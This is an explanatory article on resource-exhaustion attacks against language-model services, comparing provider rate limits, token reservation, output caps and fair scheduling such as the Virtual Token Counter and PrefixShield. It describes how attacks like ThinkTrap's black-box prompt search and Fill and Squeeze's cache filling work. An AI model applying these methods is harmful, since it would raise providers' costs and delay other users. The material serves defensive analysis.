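Kumar and colleagues tested nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 12, 13 or 46 times, depending on the set of questions. In a smaller comparison on o1, the average rose from about 920 to 13,500 tokens, and every answer was still correct. Two competing attacks in the same comparison increased reasoning by only 10% to 20% and made some answers wrong. Decoys made for one model also worked on others.

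In one example, a planted puzzle increased the reasoning for a simple factual question 27.7-fold, from 384 to 10,624 tokens. At $270 per million output tokens, the price given for GPT-5.5 Pro, the reasoning cost would rise from 10 cents to $2.87. The application's operator pays the difference if its users have free accounts or fixed subscriptions. The attacker pays nothing for each further request, and a rate limit on the attacker's own account has no effect.

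In other attacks, the attacker's own prompt contains the extra task. Wang and colleagues used one of these, ExtendAttack, to prolong reasoning in their experiments on serving software. The *ThinkTrap* prompts also come from the attacker.

Newer models still seem vulnerable. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Kumar and colleagues report that newer generations use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, at much higher prices per token, and conclude that they are more vulnerable. Longer reasoning does make each decoy more expensive, but the multiplier may not rise if the models also reason for longer on ordinary questions. The main comparison doesn't show how large the multiplier is on the latest models, because the nine it covers date from 2025 or earlier.

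### Longer answers and other users

Most of these experiments measured the attacker's own request, usually by counting tokens, which is only a rough guide to energy and time. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested an earlier attack that uses altered images to provoke long descriptions. The attack increased the number of tokens 3.9-fold, but response time 3.6-fold and energy 2.9-fold.

Long answers delay other users much more on some servers than on others. When Dong and colleagues attacked their own small cloud service, one malicious user in ten was enough to make the others wait much longer. But when Wang and colleagues made LoopLLM prompts 50% to 75% of the traffic on a server with continuous batching, other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%. Long answers mainly harm other users once the KV cache is full.

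## Do per-account rate limits protect a model service?

A provider can limit each account at the gateway before the KV cache is full. Refusing a request there uses almost no GPU time. How well this protects the GPUs depends on what the limiter counts.

### What providers limit

The table compares the rules in OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google's *Rate limits* as they stood in late 2026.

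| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Per minute and per day | Per minute | Per minute and per day |
| Input tokens | Per minute or per day | Per minute, not counting text read from the cache | Per minute |
| Output tokens | Same limit as input; the charge depends on the maximum answer length the customer sets | Per minute, counted as the model writes them | Not in the token limit |
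| Spending | Monthly limit | Monthly cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 in the standard tiers | $10, $50 or $200 in any ten minutes in the paid tiers, plus an overall cap |

Anthropic uses a token bucket, so a customer's allowance refills continuously instead of all at once every minute. When the bucket limits model tokens, each credit usually allows one token. OpenAI and Google do not name their algorithms in these documents, though Google measures spending over a rolling ten-minute window.

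All three companies apply their limits to a whole organisation or project, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more keys within one account. However, a single faulty script can use up the allowance for everyone in the organisation.

Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows a Claude Opus 5.5 customer 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A customer whose answers average more than 100 tokens will reach the output limit first, so the request limit hardly matters for most purposes.

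### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose a provider's only limit is ten requests a minute. If each answer is 400 tokens long, the model writes 4,000 tokens a minute. If each answer is 32,768 tokens long, the model writes 327,680 tokens a minute, about 82 times as many, but the limiter still counts ten requests. To keep the long answers within 4,000 tokens a minute, the provider would have to allow only one request about every eight minutes, far too few for an ordinary conversation.

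A small share of hostile requests can therefore make up most of the load. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) used prompts that make a reasoning model reconsider its conclusions. They sent 20 requests a minute to a 7-billion-parameter model on a vLLM server. When one request in ten was hostile, a backlog built up and the time to first token rose two- to threefold. On one set of maths problems, answers to ordinary prompts averaged 424 tokens, while answers to hostile prompts averaged 13,346. At those lengths, two hostile requests in every 20 would produce 78% of the output.

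Chat subscriptions that limit messages and charge a fixed fee are exposed in the same way. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes an attacker who stays within the message limit, or spreads prompts over several subscriptions, while the provider pays for every reasoning token.

Google's token limit has a similar gap because it counts only input. A 20-token prompt uses 20 tokens of the allowance even if the answer runs to 32,768. The spending limit closes much of this gap. At $10 per million output tokens, ten such answers cost $3.28, so a customer in the lowest paid tier who received ten a minute would reach the $10 limit in about three minutes.

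A monthly cap takes effect much more slowly. At the same price and rate, spending the $500 that Anthropic allows in its lowest standard tier would take two and a half hours. Anthropic then pauses the account until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The cap protects the customer's budget, but someone with a stolen key could exhaust it and lock the owner out for weeks.

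Google also lets customers set a monthly spending cap for each project. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, these caps take effect with a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. Where the ten-minute spending limit applies, it should keep that extra spending to roughly $10 in the lowest paid tier and $200 in the highest.

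### Charging for an answer of unknown length

When a request arrives, the gateway can count the tokens in the prompt but not those in the answer. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model generates them, so only the tokens customers use count towards their limits. But a burst of requests can get in before any of them has produced much output.

For example, suppose an account may receive 400,000 output tokens a minute and starts 1,000 requests at once. If each answer is 32,768 tokens long, the provider has accepted 33 million tokens of work, or 82 minutes of the account's allowance. The limiter can refuse the next request, but it has to stop or slow the running ones to reduce the load.

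The alternative is to reserve the maximum and refund what the customer does not use. Most services let a customer set a maximum answer length, $m$. For a prompt of $p$ tokens and an answer that turns out to have $n$, the limiter makes two entries:

$$\text{charge at the start} = p + m, \qquad \text{refund at the end} = m - n.$$

In an example from Databricks' *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*, the customer allows up to 500 output tokens, the model writes 350, and Databricks returns the unused 150 to the customer's allowance. A limiter that reserved 32,768 tokens per request would have admitted only 12 of the 1,000 requests in the earlier burst.

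The reservation should also cover hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* explains that the maximum customers set includes both reasoning tokens and visible text, so a reservation at OpenAI can cover both.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, counts each output token as 5, 10 or 15 tokens of quota for many models, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. In one of its examples, a request has 4,000 input tokens that count towards the quota and a maximum answer of 32,000 tokens. Bedrock deducts 36,000 tokens from the quota at the start. The answer has only 1,000 tokens, which count five times, so the final deduction is 9,000 and Bedrock returns 27,000 to the customer's quota.

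The initial deduction understates the worst case because it leaves out the weight. If the same request had used all 32,000 output tokens, the final deduction would have been 164,000, more than four times the initial one. AWS corrects the deduction periodically while the model writes, so it refuses later requests sooner, but a burst can still commit more work than the quota allows. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a separate output limit on a newer Bedrock endpoint, which cuts an answer off when the customer reaches that limit. This strictly bounds the work but leaves some answers unfinished.

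Reservation unnecessarily restricts honest customers who leave the maximum high. With an allowance of 400,000 tokens and a maximum of 32,768, a customer can start only 12 requests in a burst, although the allowance would cover 1,000 answers of 400 tokens. OpenAI and AWS advise setting the maximum close to the expected length.

Customers with long tasks cannot follow that advice. Databricks lists an output limit of 25,000 tokens per answer for the open model GPT OSS 120B, but its pay-per-token service allows only 10,000 output tokens a minute and rejects any request that reserves more. Under these rules, a customer who asked for the longest possible answer would be refused even if nobody else was using the service, and would have to pay for dedicated capacity.

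Most answers are far shorter than the maximum. In one record of 1.4 million requests to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, the average answer had 125 tokens and 99% had no more than 1,586, according to *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (2026). Reserving 32,768 tokens for each request would set aside 262 times the average answer length. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026) calls planning only for the worst case "unnecessarily conservative" and recommends separating capacity planning from the decision to admit each request.

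A provider could therefore reserve 1,586 tokens and add more when an answer runs over. This would work well for ordinary traffic, but forecasts based on past customers are least reliable during an attack, because an attacker would make every hostile request among the longest 1%.

Refunding unused tokens recovers much of the capacity that reservations tie up. Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, sent requests with random answer lengths to a simulated model API. When they reserved the maximum for every request and refunded the unused tokens, they used 94% of the API's token limit, compared with 74% without refunds.

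### ThinkTrap: an attack at ten requests a minute

*ThinkTrap*, which Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tests what an attacker can do within a limit of ten requests a minute. The attacker can send prompts and measure the answers but cannot access the model's parameters.

The attack program first searches for prompts that produce long answers. It sends the target a set of 20-token prompts, measures the length of each answer, and uses the results to choose the next set. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the program adjusts only 20 numbers. It uses a fixed random matrix to expand these into a numerical description of a whole prompt, then uses the vocabulary of an open model to turn that description into text.

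Li and colleagues tried this on eight models and counted an attack as successful if the answer reached about 4,096 tokens, the limit they set. On four of the models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a search that used 10,000 tokens was enough. On the others, the search needed up to 100,000. At the time, a successful prompt cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1, 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 cents for an OpenAI reasoning model.

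The searches took between a few minutes and an hour, so a request limit would have slowed them far less than it would have slowed the earlier search for sponge examples.

Prompts made for one model often failed on others. Li and colleagues tested prompts developed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on other models. Other Llama models answered in fewer than 800 tokens, and unrelated models such as Gemini 2.0 usually did too. Models trained on the same DeepSeek data often wrote more than 4,096 tokens, so the weakness seems to come from this later training rather than the Llama design. An attacker usually has to search for new prompts for each target, but at these prices that is a minor obstacle.

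Running the attack costs more than the search. At DeepSeek R1's price of $2.15 per million output tokens, a 32,768-token answer costs 7 cents, and ten a minute cost $42 an hour. A free tier or a fixed subscription would remove most of that cost.

To measure the damage, Li and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter model on their own server with four NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards from 2018. They allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens and sent 100 hostile prompts at ten a minute. Each prompt added about four minutes of computation, so the delay grew steadily. Memory use on the busiest card rose from at most 4 gigabytes to 8. After the 80th prompt, the server ran out of memory, and many requests failed or timed out.

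### Output caps, repetition detection and fair scheduling

Li and colleagues repeated the test with shorter maximum answers. The last column of the table shows how many tokens a second the server would have to write if every answer reached the cap:

| Maximum answer | Effect of ten hostile prompts a minute | Output needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | Almost the same as with no cap | 171 tokens a second |
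| 256 tokens | Still a significant slowdown | 43 tokens a second |
| 128 tokens | Delay and throughput stayed stable | 21 tokens a second |

They conclude that output caps are not a practical defence, because few customers would accept answers capped at 128 tokens. The table suggests that the server could generate only about 21 to 43 tokens a second. Ten ordinary 400-token answers a minute would require about 67 tokens a second, so honest customers might have overloaded it too. The single GPU in the Akamai engineer's test generated over 1,000 tokens a second with a model of similar size.

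The software probably explains much of the difference. The test ran on the Transformers library, a general-purpose toolkit, and a serving framework with continuous batching would probably have handled a far heavier load. The results show that a cap has to suit the server's capacity, but not that a cap of 1,024 tokens would fail on a production system.

The length limit on answers caps the strength of an attack that drives answers to that limit, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also points out. Wang and colleagues found that a strict length limit neutralised their own attack on Llama 3.1, but they doubt that providers can keep such limits while customers want to process ever longer documents.

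Asking the model to be brief is a gentler but weaker measure. When Miao and colleagues added such instructions, the average answer to a hostile prompt fell from 13,346 tokens to between 5,088 and 7,809, still at least 12 times the usual length.

Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a better server, again sending ten hostile prompts a minute. The server had eight Huawei Ascend 910B AI accelerators and ran a 70-billion-parameter model. Its software handled requests in the order they arrived.

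One defence stopped an answer early if any four-token sequence recurred too often. The server still collapsed after only a few tens of hostile prompts, because many of the answers repeated ideas in different words and the detector missed them. The detector also had to check every customer's output, which reduced throughput from the start.

The other defence was a form of fair scheduling. The service generated up to 1,024 tokens at a time for each request, then made it wait behind the others. This kept the service running when one user attacked, but it frequently interrupted legitimate long tasks. Li and colleagues expect the queue to become congested if several users attack at once.

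The paper's account of this defence is not entirely consistent. In one passage, the scheduler pauses a request, saves its state and resumes it later. In another, it ends the answer at the limit and frees the memory. If the scheduler ended the answers, the experiment mainly shows that a cap of 1,024 tokens works on a stronger server, which would contradict the conclusion from the consumer cards. If it paused them, the saved state still had to be stored somewhere.

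The load tests did not include any commercial service. For ethical reasons, Li and colleagues sent companies such as OpenAI and Google only a small number of queries, within normal use, and reported the problem to all the providers in October 2025. Their experiments show that commercial models can produce very long answers to short prompts, but not that ten such requests a minute would slow a service with thousands of GPUs. In their conference slides, they call rate limiting insufficient, but the limit they tested was on requests. A limit on output tokens would have restricted the same attack much more.

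### What fixed limits do to automated workflows

Rate limits can also cause outages without an attacker. Many companies use a fixed number of software workers that call a model provider to automate tasks such as reading incoming documents and drafting replies. All of a company's customers share the limit that the provider sets for that company.

When the provider refuses a call, the worker usually waits and tries again, and it cannot do anything else in the meantime. If one busy customer's calls keep hitting the limit, they can occupy every worker, and customers who send very little have to wait as well. Refused calls can also count towards the limit, as they do at OpenAI, so frequent retries use up the allowance for later calls. Kosorin and colleagues describe the result as a self-inflicted denial of service.

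Kosorin and colleagues tested remedies on a simulated API that accepted 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second. With requests of 400 tokens, the token limit allowed only 30 requests a second, so a throttle set to 60 never took effect. The API refused 41.1% of calls, almost the same share as with simple retries. Their own gate counts tokens as well as requests and makes a call wait before it is sent, which frees the worker for other jobs. It reduced refusals to 6.1%.

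Counting tokens also made the sharing fairer. In another test, one customer sent 800-token requests and two others sent 80-token requests. With simple retries, the first customer received 1.76 times its fair share and the others about half of theirs. With the gate, the first received 0.99 times its fair share and the others about 0.80 times theirs.

The simulated API did not count refused calls towards the limit, so retries may do more harm on a real service. The gate must be given the provider's limits in advance, and its calculations are correct only if nobody else is using the allowance. If someone used a stolen key, the provider would start refusing calls that the gate had approved.

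OpenAI may also refuse requests from a customer whose traffic rises too quickly, even if that traffic is still below the limits on requests and tokens. Its rule of thumb is that traffic above a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about an hour and a half. This gives the provider time to react to a sudden flood, but it also delays a large customer clearing a backlog after an outage, much as a connection limit delays a factory's sensors after a power cut.

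### What a limit has to count

Even a limit on output tokens per minute does not control how much GPU memory an account uses. Suppose an account receives $R$ output tokens a second in answers of $L$ tokens, each written at $v$ tokens a second. On average it has $R/v$ requests running. If the prompts are short and each token needs $\kappa$ bytes of KV cache, the account occupies about

$$\frac{R}{v}\cdot\frac{\kappa L}{2}$$

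bytes. At 400,000 tokens a minute and 30 tokens a second per answer, about 222 requests run at once. On the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier cost estimate, they need about 17 GiB if the answers have 500 tokens, but about 1,100 GiB if they have 32,768. That is more than the free memory of two servers with eight GPUs each. The account stays at the same number of tokens per minute in both cases.

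MQTT brokers have the same problem with slow connections, and the remedy is similar. The provider has to limit the resources an account holds at any moment as well as how fast it sends requests.

A limit on simultaneous requests helps, but it is crude if the requests differ in length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one NVIDIA H100 GPU had room for 245,088 tokens of cache alongside a 14-billion-parameter model. By division, that is enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768. An account limited to ten simultaneous requests could fill the cache with long ones but use less than a tenth of it with short ones. Limiting the total number of tokens that an account's running requests may hold, with the maximum length reserved for each, would be more accurate.

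Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, proposes allowances in three units: tokens per second, bytes of KV cache and simultaneous requests. The gateway admits a request only if the prompt and the longest possible answer fit within the customer's token allowance and the customer does not already have too many requests running. When the service is full, it refuses low-priority customers first.

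In Cunningham's test, a small server could run 16 requests at once, and customers with guaranteed and low-priority service together wanted 22. With the allowances in place, 99% of guaranteed requests received their first token within 1.2 seconds. When the server accepted everything, the 99th-percentile wait rose above 19 seconds. All the requests were short, with 64 tokens in and 64 out, so the test shows the value of limiting simultaneous requests but does not test the memory limit. Cunningham also compared the allowances with no limits at all, not with the token limits that providers already use.

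Even when allowances are set in the right units, each one applies to a single account, and together they can exceed what the provider's servers can deliver. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, and Google says actual capacity may vary. OpenAI returns a separate error when a model is overloaded, and a customer can receive it while well within its own limits.

Suppose a provider can generate 40 million tokens a minute and has 1,000 customers, each allowed 400,000. The service works because most customers use only a small part of their allowance at any time. If 100 accounts use all of theirs at once, the service reaches capacity even though no account has exceeded its limit. The limiter cannot distinguish 100 busy companies from one attacker with 100 accounts.

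## Can the server's scheduler keep one customer's load from delaying the others?

Once the gateway has admitted a prompt, the server's scheduler determines when it runs. This resembles traffic shaping, where an IoT gateway can hold back routine readings so that alarms leave first. The scheduler can likewise hold back a busy customer's prompts so that other customers' start sooner. But a packet frees its place in the queue as soon as the gateway sends it, while a running prompt occupies GPU memory until its answer ends, and the finish time isn't known in advance.

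### Continuous batching step by step

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous batching as two loops that run side by side. One loop puts each new prompt in a waiting queue. The other runs the GPU, generating one token for every request in the batch and removing requests that have finished. If the batch then has room, this loop takes prompts from the queue, performs their prefill and adds them to the batch. Many servers check for room only every few steps.

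The simplest rule for choosing the next prompt is first come, first served. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, attribute this rule to both vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving framework. Wang and colleagues add, from SGLang's code, that by default it prefers prompts whose opening text is already in its cache, and switches to order of arrival when more than 128 requests are waiting. In a flood, both frameworks therefore serve requests in order of arrival.

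Suppose a GPU can run four requests at once and writes 30 tokens a second for each. One request needs 9,000 tokens, which takes five minutes, and three need 150 tokens each, which takes five seconds. Twelve more short requests are waiting. Under static batching, an older method, the server starts a new batch only after every request in the current batch has finished, so all twelve wait five minutes. With continuous batching, three places become free every five seconds, and the last of the twelve starts after 20 seconds. Without the long request, it would have started after 15 seconds.

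### Why long answers alone do little harm

The same effect explains why LoopLLM prompts raised other users' time to first token by only 3% to 5.7% in Wang and colleagues' test. Their vLLM server ran the model Qwen3-8B with a batch size of 16. As in the example, each long answer occupied one of the batch's 16 places while short requests started and finished in the others.

They estimate that a hostile request with prefill time $T_{\text{prefill}}$ delays the first token of another user's answer by at most about

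$$\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

on a server with $B$ places. For 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, that is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer does not appear in the formula.

However, the formula assumes that memory is not full and that utilisation stays below $1 - 1/B$ (94% for 16 places). Long answers raise utilisation. In the example with four places, four requests of 9,000 tokens would fill the server and make everyone else wait five minutes.

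Long answers also slow every decoding step for the whole batch, an effect that *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) calls a "batching externality". In Wang and colleagues' test, this slowdown added about 5 milliseconds per token, or 7%, which most readers would not notice.

### What changes when memory is full

Suppose a server's cache can hold 100,000 tokens and running requests already occupy 95,000. The first prompt in the queue is a document of 10,000 tokens, and behind it are 20 prompts of 200 tokens each. All 20 would fit in the free space, but a strict first-come scheduler makes them wait until there is room for the document, a problem called head-of-line blocking.

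Meanwhile, the running answers keep growing until the scheduler has to interrupt one of them (preemption). vLLM usually evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue. Recent versions recompute the request's cache later instead of copying it back from slower memory.

Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack exploits both effects. The attacker first fills the shared cache with long answers, then keeps it at the limit with smaller requests. An outside attacker cannot see how full the cache is but can estimate it from the speed of the answers to its own requests, which slow down as the cache fills.

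The table gives other users' average time to first token on vLLM, in seconds, with the number of evictions in brackets. ExtendAttack is the older attack that prolongs a model's reasoning.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 (0) | 0.13 (0) | 0.08 (0) |
| Engorgio | 0.12 (0) | 0.13 (0) | 0.10 (0) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 (1,104) | 3.46 (3,414) | 1.07 (89) |
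| ExtendAttack | 0.85 (538) | 10.55 (3,179) | 13.29 (773) |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts | 11.05 (618) | 97.83 (1,367) | 5.31 (1,098) |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 (524) | 104.50 (1,380) | 16.08 (506) |

Delays were very uneven across requests. In the plain-text attack on Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% waited about 400 seconds or more, which accounts for at least 4 seconds of the 11-second average.

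In a separate test on the same model, long prompts alone raised the average wait to 3.6 seconds. Small prompts alone left it at 0.1 seconds, because they never filled the memory. The full attack raised it to 12.1 seconds.

Wang and colleagues call the older attacks "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems, but their results support this only when there is spare memory. Engorgio caused no evictions or delay, but LoopLLM and ExtendAttack both caused evictions. On Gemma3-12B, ExtendAttack raised the average wait about 80-fold, to 10.55 seconds. On the DeepSeek model, it delayed users more than Fill and Squeeze did with plain-text prompts, and cost less. LoopLLM barely affected Qwen3-8B in the first test but made the model's users wait 12 times as long in this one.

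The older attacks did even more damage on SGLang. With Gemma3-12B, the average wait was 201 seconds under Engorgio and 267 under LoopLLM, compared with 212 under Fill and Squeeze. SGLang reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens for each request it admits. If every request allows an answer that long, about 24 requests reserve an entire 100,000-token cache, even if the answers turn out to be short. Reserving the maximum in a shared cache therefore makes the cache easier to fill, although doing so at the gateway limits how much work one account can start.

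### Why ThinkTrap's servers failed

The server failures in the *ThinkTrap* experiments do not contradict the 3% to 5.7% result, because the servers and settings were very different.

Li and colleagues ran their first test on consumer graphics cards with the general-purpose Transformers library. Ten prompts arrived each minute, and together they required about 40 minutes of computation. A server can keep up with this load only by processing many requests together, which continuous batching is designed to do.

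The second server had far more memory, 512 gigabytes, and used Huawei's serving software, MindIE. If answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, as in the first test, and generated at 30 tokens a second, each full-length answer would take 18 minutes. Ten such requests a minute would therefore keep about 180 running at once. On a 70-billion-parameter model, their caches would need roughly 900 gibibytes, far more than the server had. Continuous batching would not have prevented this failure, although a limit on each customer's memory might have.

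### Fair queueing with the Virtual Token Counter

Network engineers have long used fair queueing to stop one sender from monopolising a link. The equipment tracks how much data it has sent for each sender and next serves the sender with the lowest total. Sheng and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in the Virtual Token Counter (VTC).

The scheduler keeps a counter $c_i$ for each customer $i$. It increases the counter when it admits a prompt of $p$ tokens, and again for each token of the answer:

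$$c_i \leftarrow c_i + w_p\,p \quad\text{(on admission)}, \qquad c_i \leftarrow c_i + w_q \quad\text{(per output token)}.$$

In the experiments, each input token added 1 to the customer's counter ($w_p = 1$) and each output token added 2 ($w_q = 2$). Whenever there is room in the batch, the scheduler takes the oldest waiting prompt from the customer with the lowest counter. If customer A's counter is at 5,000 and customer B's is at 3,000, B goes first. A 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer then raise B's counter to 6,000, so A's next prompt has priority. The scheduler doesn't need the length of an answer in advance, because it counts each token as the model generates it.

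When a customer returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises that customer's counter to at least the lowest counter among customers already waiting. Without this step, an attacker could stay idle for a day and then claim a day's worth of priority. A token bucket also limits saved-up credit, but it refuses requests above the limit even when the server is idle, whereas VTC only changes the order in which it serves requests.

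If customers $f$ and $g$ both have prompts waiting throughout a period, the amounts of service they receive, $W_f$ and $W_g$, satisfy

$$|W_f - W_g| \le 2\max(w_p L_{\text{input}},\; w_q M),$$

where $L_{\text{input}}$ is the longest permitted prompt and $M$ is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. The bound is the same for a minute as for a day, so a customer cannot keep gaining on the others by sending more. Sheng and colleagues also prove that any scheduler that fills all available memory and never interrupts a request can produce a gap of at least $w_q M$. VTC is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for such schedulers.

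The permitted gap grows with the server's memory. In the main tests, $M$ was 10,000, which allows a gap of 20,000 output tokens. The eight-GPU server from the earlier cost estimate has room for about 1.5 million tokens, which allows a gap of 3 million.

Sheng and colleagues tested VTC with a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, using ten minutes of rescaled traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. They treated the traffic for each of 27 models as one customer. A smaller service gap means fairer treatment:

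| Method | Average service gap | Largest service gap | Throughput (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 434 | 760 | 777 |
| VTC | 252 | 368 | 779 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 84 | 144 | 340 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 196 | 447 | 694 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 309 | 694 | 747 |

The VTC scheduler served customers more evenly than first come, first served without reducing throughput. A limit of 20 requests a minute produced a smaller average gap in service between customers than VTC did, but reduced throughput by 11%. In another test of VTC, one customer gradually increased its traffic to more than half of the server's capacity, and the response time of a second customer with modest traffic stayed roughly the same.

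Every request in that second test had 256 input tokens and 256 output tokens, and no answer in the Chatbot Arena traffic exceeded 977 tokens. The experiments therefore show that VTC contains a flood of ordinary prompts, but none of them tested answers of 30,000 tokens.

### Where fair queueing falls short

An attacker can fill the cache with long answers when nobody else is waiting. The next customer to arrive has the lowest counter and goes to the front of the queue, but the cache is still full. VTC as published never interrupts a running answer, so the customer has to wait until one ends.

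Wang and colleagues expect fair queueing to remove most head-of-line blocking, but they did not measure this, and VTC's published algorithm gives some reason for doubt. Like vLLM, VTC stops admitting requests if the prompt it has chosen does not fit in memory. A large prompt from a customer with a low counter can therefore still block small prompts from everyone else.

Sheng and colleagues also give a limit on how long a customer with nothing running or waiting has to wait before the next request starts. The limit is

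$$\frac{2(n-1)\max(w_p L_{\text{input}},\, w_q M)}{a}$$

seconds, where $n$ is the number of customers and $a$ is the least service the server delivers per second. With $M$ at 10,000, two customers and $a$ at 1,000 weighted tokens a second, the limit is 40 seconds. With 100 customers it is 66 minutes. Typical waits should be far shorter, but the guarantee is too weak to promise a busy service's customers a quick reply.

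Interrupting long answers closes some of these gaps. Li and colleagues based the scheduler in the *ThinkTrap* test on VTC, but it interrupted answers every 1,024 tokens. It withstood a single attacker but disrupted legitimate long tasks. VTC itself lets a long answer run without interruption once it has started. The answer raises the customer's counter, so their next request has to wait longer if the server is busy.

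Customers with equal counters may still receive unequal service. *Equinox* (2025) argues that many short requests and a few long ones can add up to the same number of tokens but receive very different service. Lee and colleagues add that the work per token varies with the length of the context, and that small delays accumulate when a task needs many calls in a row.

One proposed measure of delay is slowdown, the time a task takes on the shared server, including waiting, divided by the time it would take alone. A ten-second task that takes 30 seconds has a slowdown of 3, while a ten-minute task that takes 12 minutes has a slowdown of only 1.2. Duru, a scheduler based on this measure, estimates slowdown during the task, adjusts it for the overall load and gives priority to tasks that have fallen furthest behind their fair share. It reduced the 99th percentile of adjusted slowdown by an average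 of 44.4% while delivering 91.8% to 127.4% of the throughput of existing systems.

This measure is more favourable to long tasks because it compares each task with its own normal duration. However, Duru defines a fair share as capacity divided equally among active tasks, not among customers. An attacker who starts 100 tasks is therefore entitled to 100 shares unless the provider also limits tasks per customer.

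### Memory quotas

Giving each customer a quota of KV cache prevents any one of them from filling it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI machines shared within an organisation, says that vLLM's basic memory manager, PagedAttention, enforces no such quotas between tenants. The standard sets quotas for the whole machine, each department and each user session.

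Wang and colleagues expect a quota set below the cache's saturation point to stop the filling stage, but they did not test one. Sheng and colleagues point out that limiting each customer's memory would tighten VTC's fairness bound but could leave memory idle while requests wait.

The right size for each customer's share of the cache is hard to choose. If 50 customers split a cache of 1.5 million tokens equally, each gets about 30,000, too few for a single answer of 32,768 tokens. The provider could instead allow each customer 10% of the cache, assuming that few will use their full share at once. One customer could then run several long answers, but ten customers together could fill the cache.

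Wang and Buyya (2026), in *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches*, measured what fixed quotas waste in a related kind of memory, the prefix cache, which lets a server skip part of the prefill when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. They divided the cache equally between two customer groups. When one group was idle, the other could still use only half the space and found 18% of its prompt text in the cache, compared with 99% when it could use the whole cache. Its 95th-percentile time to first token was 277 milliseconds with half the cache and 38 milliseconds with all of it.

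A quota can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop. In one experiment without a quota, an attacker slowly introduced new prefixes, and the victim's hit rate, the share of its prompt text already in the cache, fell from 99% to 93%. Under a fixed quota, the hit rate was zero because the victim was rotating among four long prefixes that together needed more than its half of the space, so the server deleted each one before its next use.

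### Letting small requests pass

Head-of-line blocking is easier to remove. In the earlier example, the scheduler could skip the 10,000-token document and start the 20 short prompts behind it. Wang and colleagues discuss this change but leave testing it to future work.

The customer with the document may then never be served, because short prompts can keep arriving and take each piece of memory as it becomes free. A scheduler could limit how many times other requests may pass a waiting one, but once a large request reached that limit, it would block the queue again. An attacker could also switch to small requests to take the free memory.

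The server could also evict the request using the most memory instead of the newest one, which would make the attacker's long answers more likely to be evicted first. But a legitimate customer generating a long report would also be more likely to be evicted, and recomputing a large request takes longer than recomputing a small one. With either change, long answers would still slow down other customers' text because they share the GPU's memory bandwidth.

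A provider can also hide the timing that Fill and Squeeze relies on by sending text in larger pieces. Everyone's answers would then appear less smoothly, and the attacker could still send prompts without knowing how full the cache was. Wang and colleagues tested their estimator on a production service running a 235-billion-parameter model on two sets of GPUs, observing ordinary traffic without attacking the service. The estimates of memory use were correct 68% of the time, down from 87% on their own test server, so a more complex system weakens the signal but does not remove it.

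### PrefixShield

Saved prefixes remain in memory after a request ends, so a customer can push out other customers' prefixes even when none of its requests are running. VTC does not count this effect. Wang and Buyya's system, PrefixShield, tracks which customer caused it.

PrefixShield gives each customer group a balance that works like a token bucket, with memory blocks of 16 tokens as its units. If the balance was $B(t_0)$ at the last update, the refill rate is $\rho$ and the maximum balance is $\beta$, then after the group creates $n$ new blocks at time $t$ the balance is

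$$B(t) = \min\{\beta,\; B(t_0) + \rho\,(t - t_0)\} - n.$$

Reusing an existing prefix does not reduce a group's balance. The balance can fall below zero, unlike in an ordinary token bucket, and the group can still create blocks. PrefixShield acts on this debt only when space runs short. It then deletes prefixes from the group with the largest debt, adjusted for service tier, starting with those that have not proved useful. A group in debt cannot protect its prefixes by requesting them again.

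In the tests, a standard customer had a refill rate of 40 blocks a second and a maximum balance of 192 blocks. A new prefix of 1,536 tokens takes 96 blocks, so a customer sending one every second goes into debt within a few seconds. If the debt reaches 560 blocks, it clears 14 seconds after the customer stops sending.

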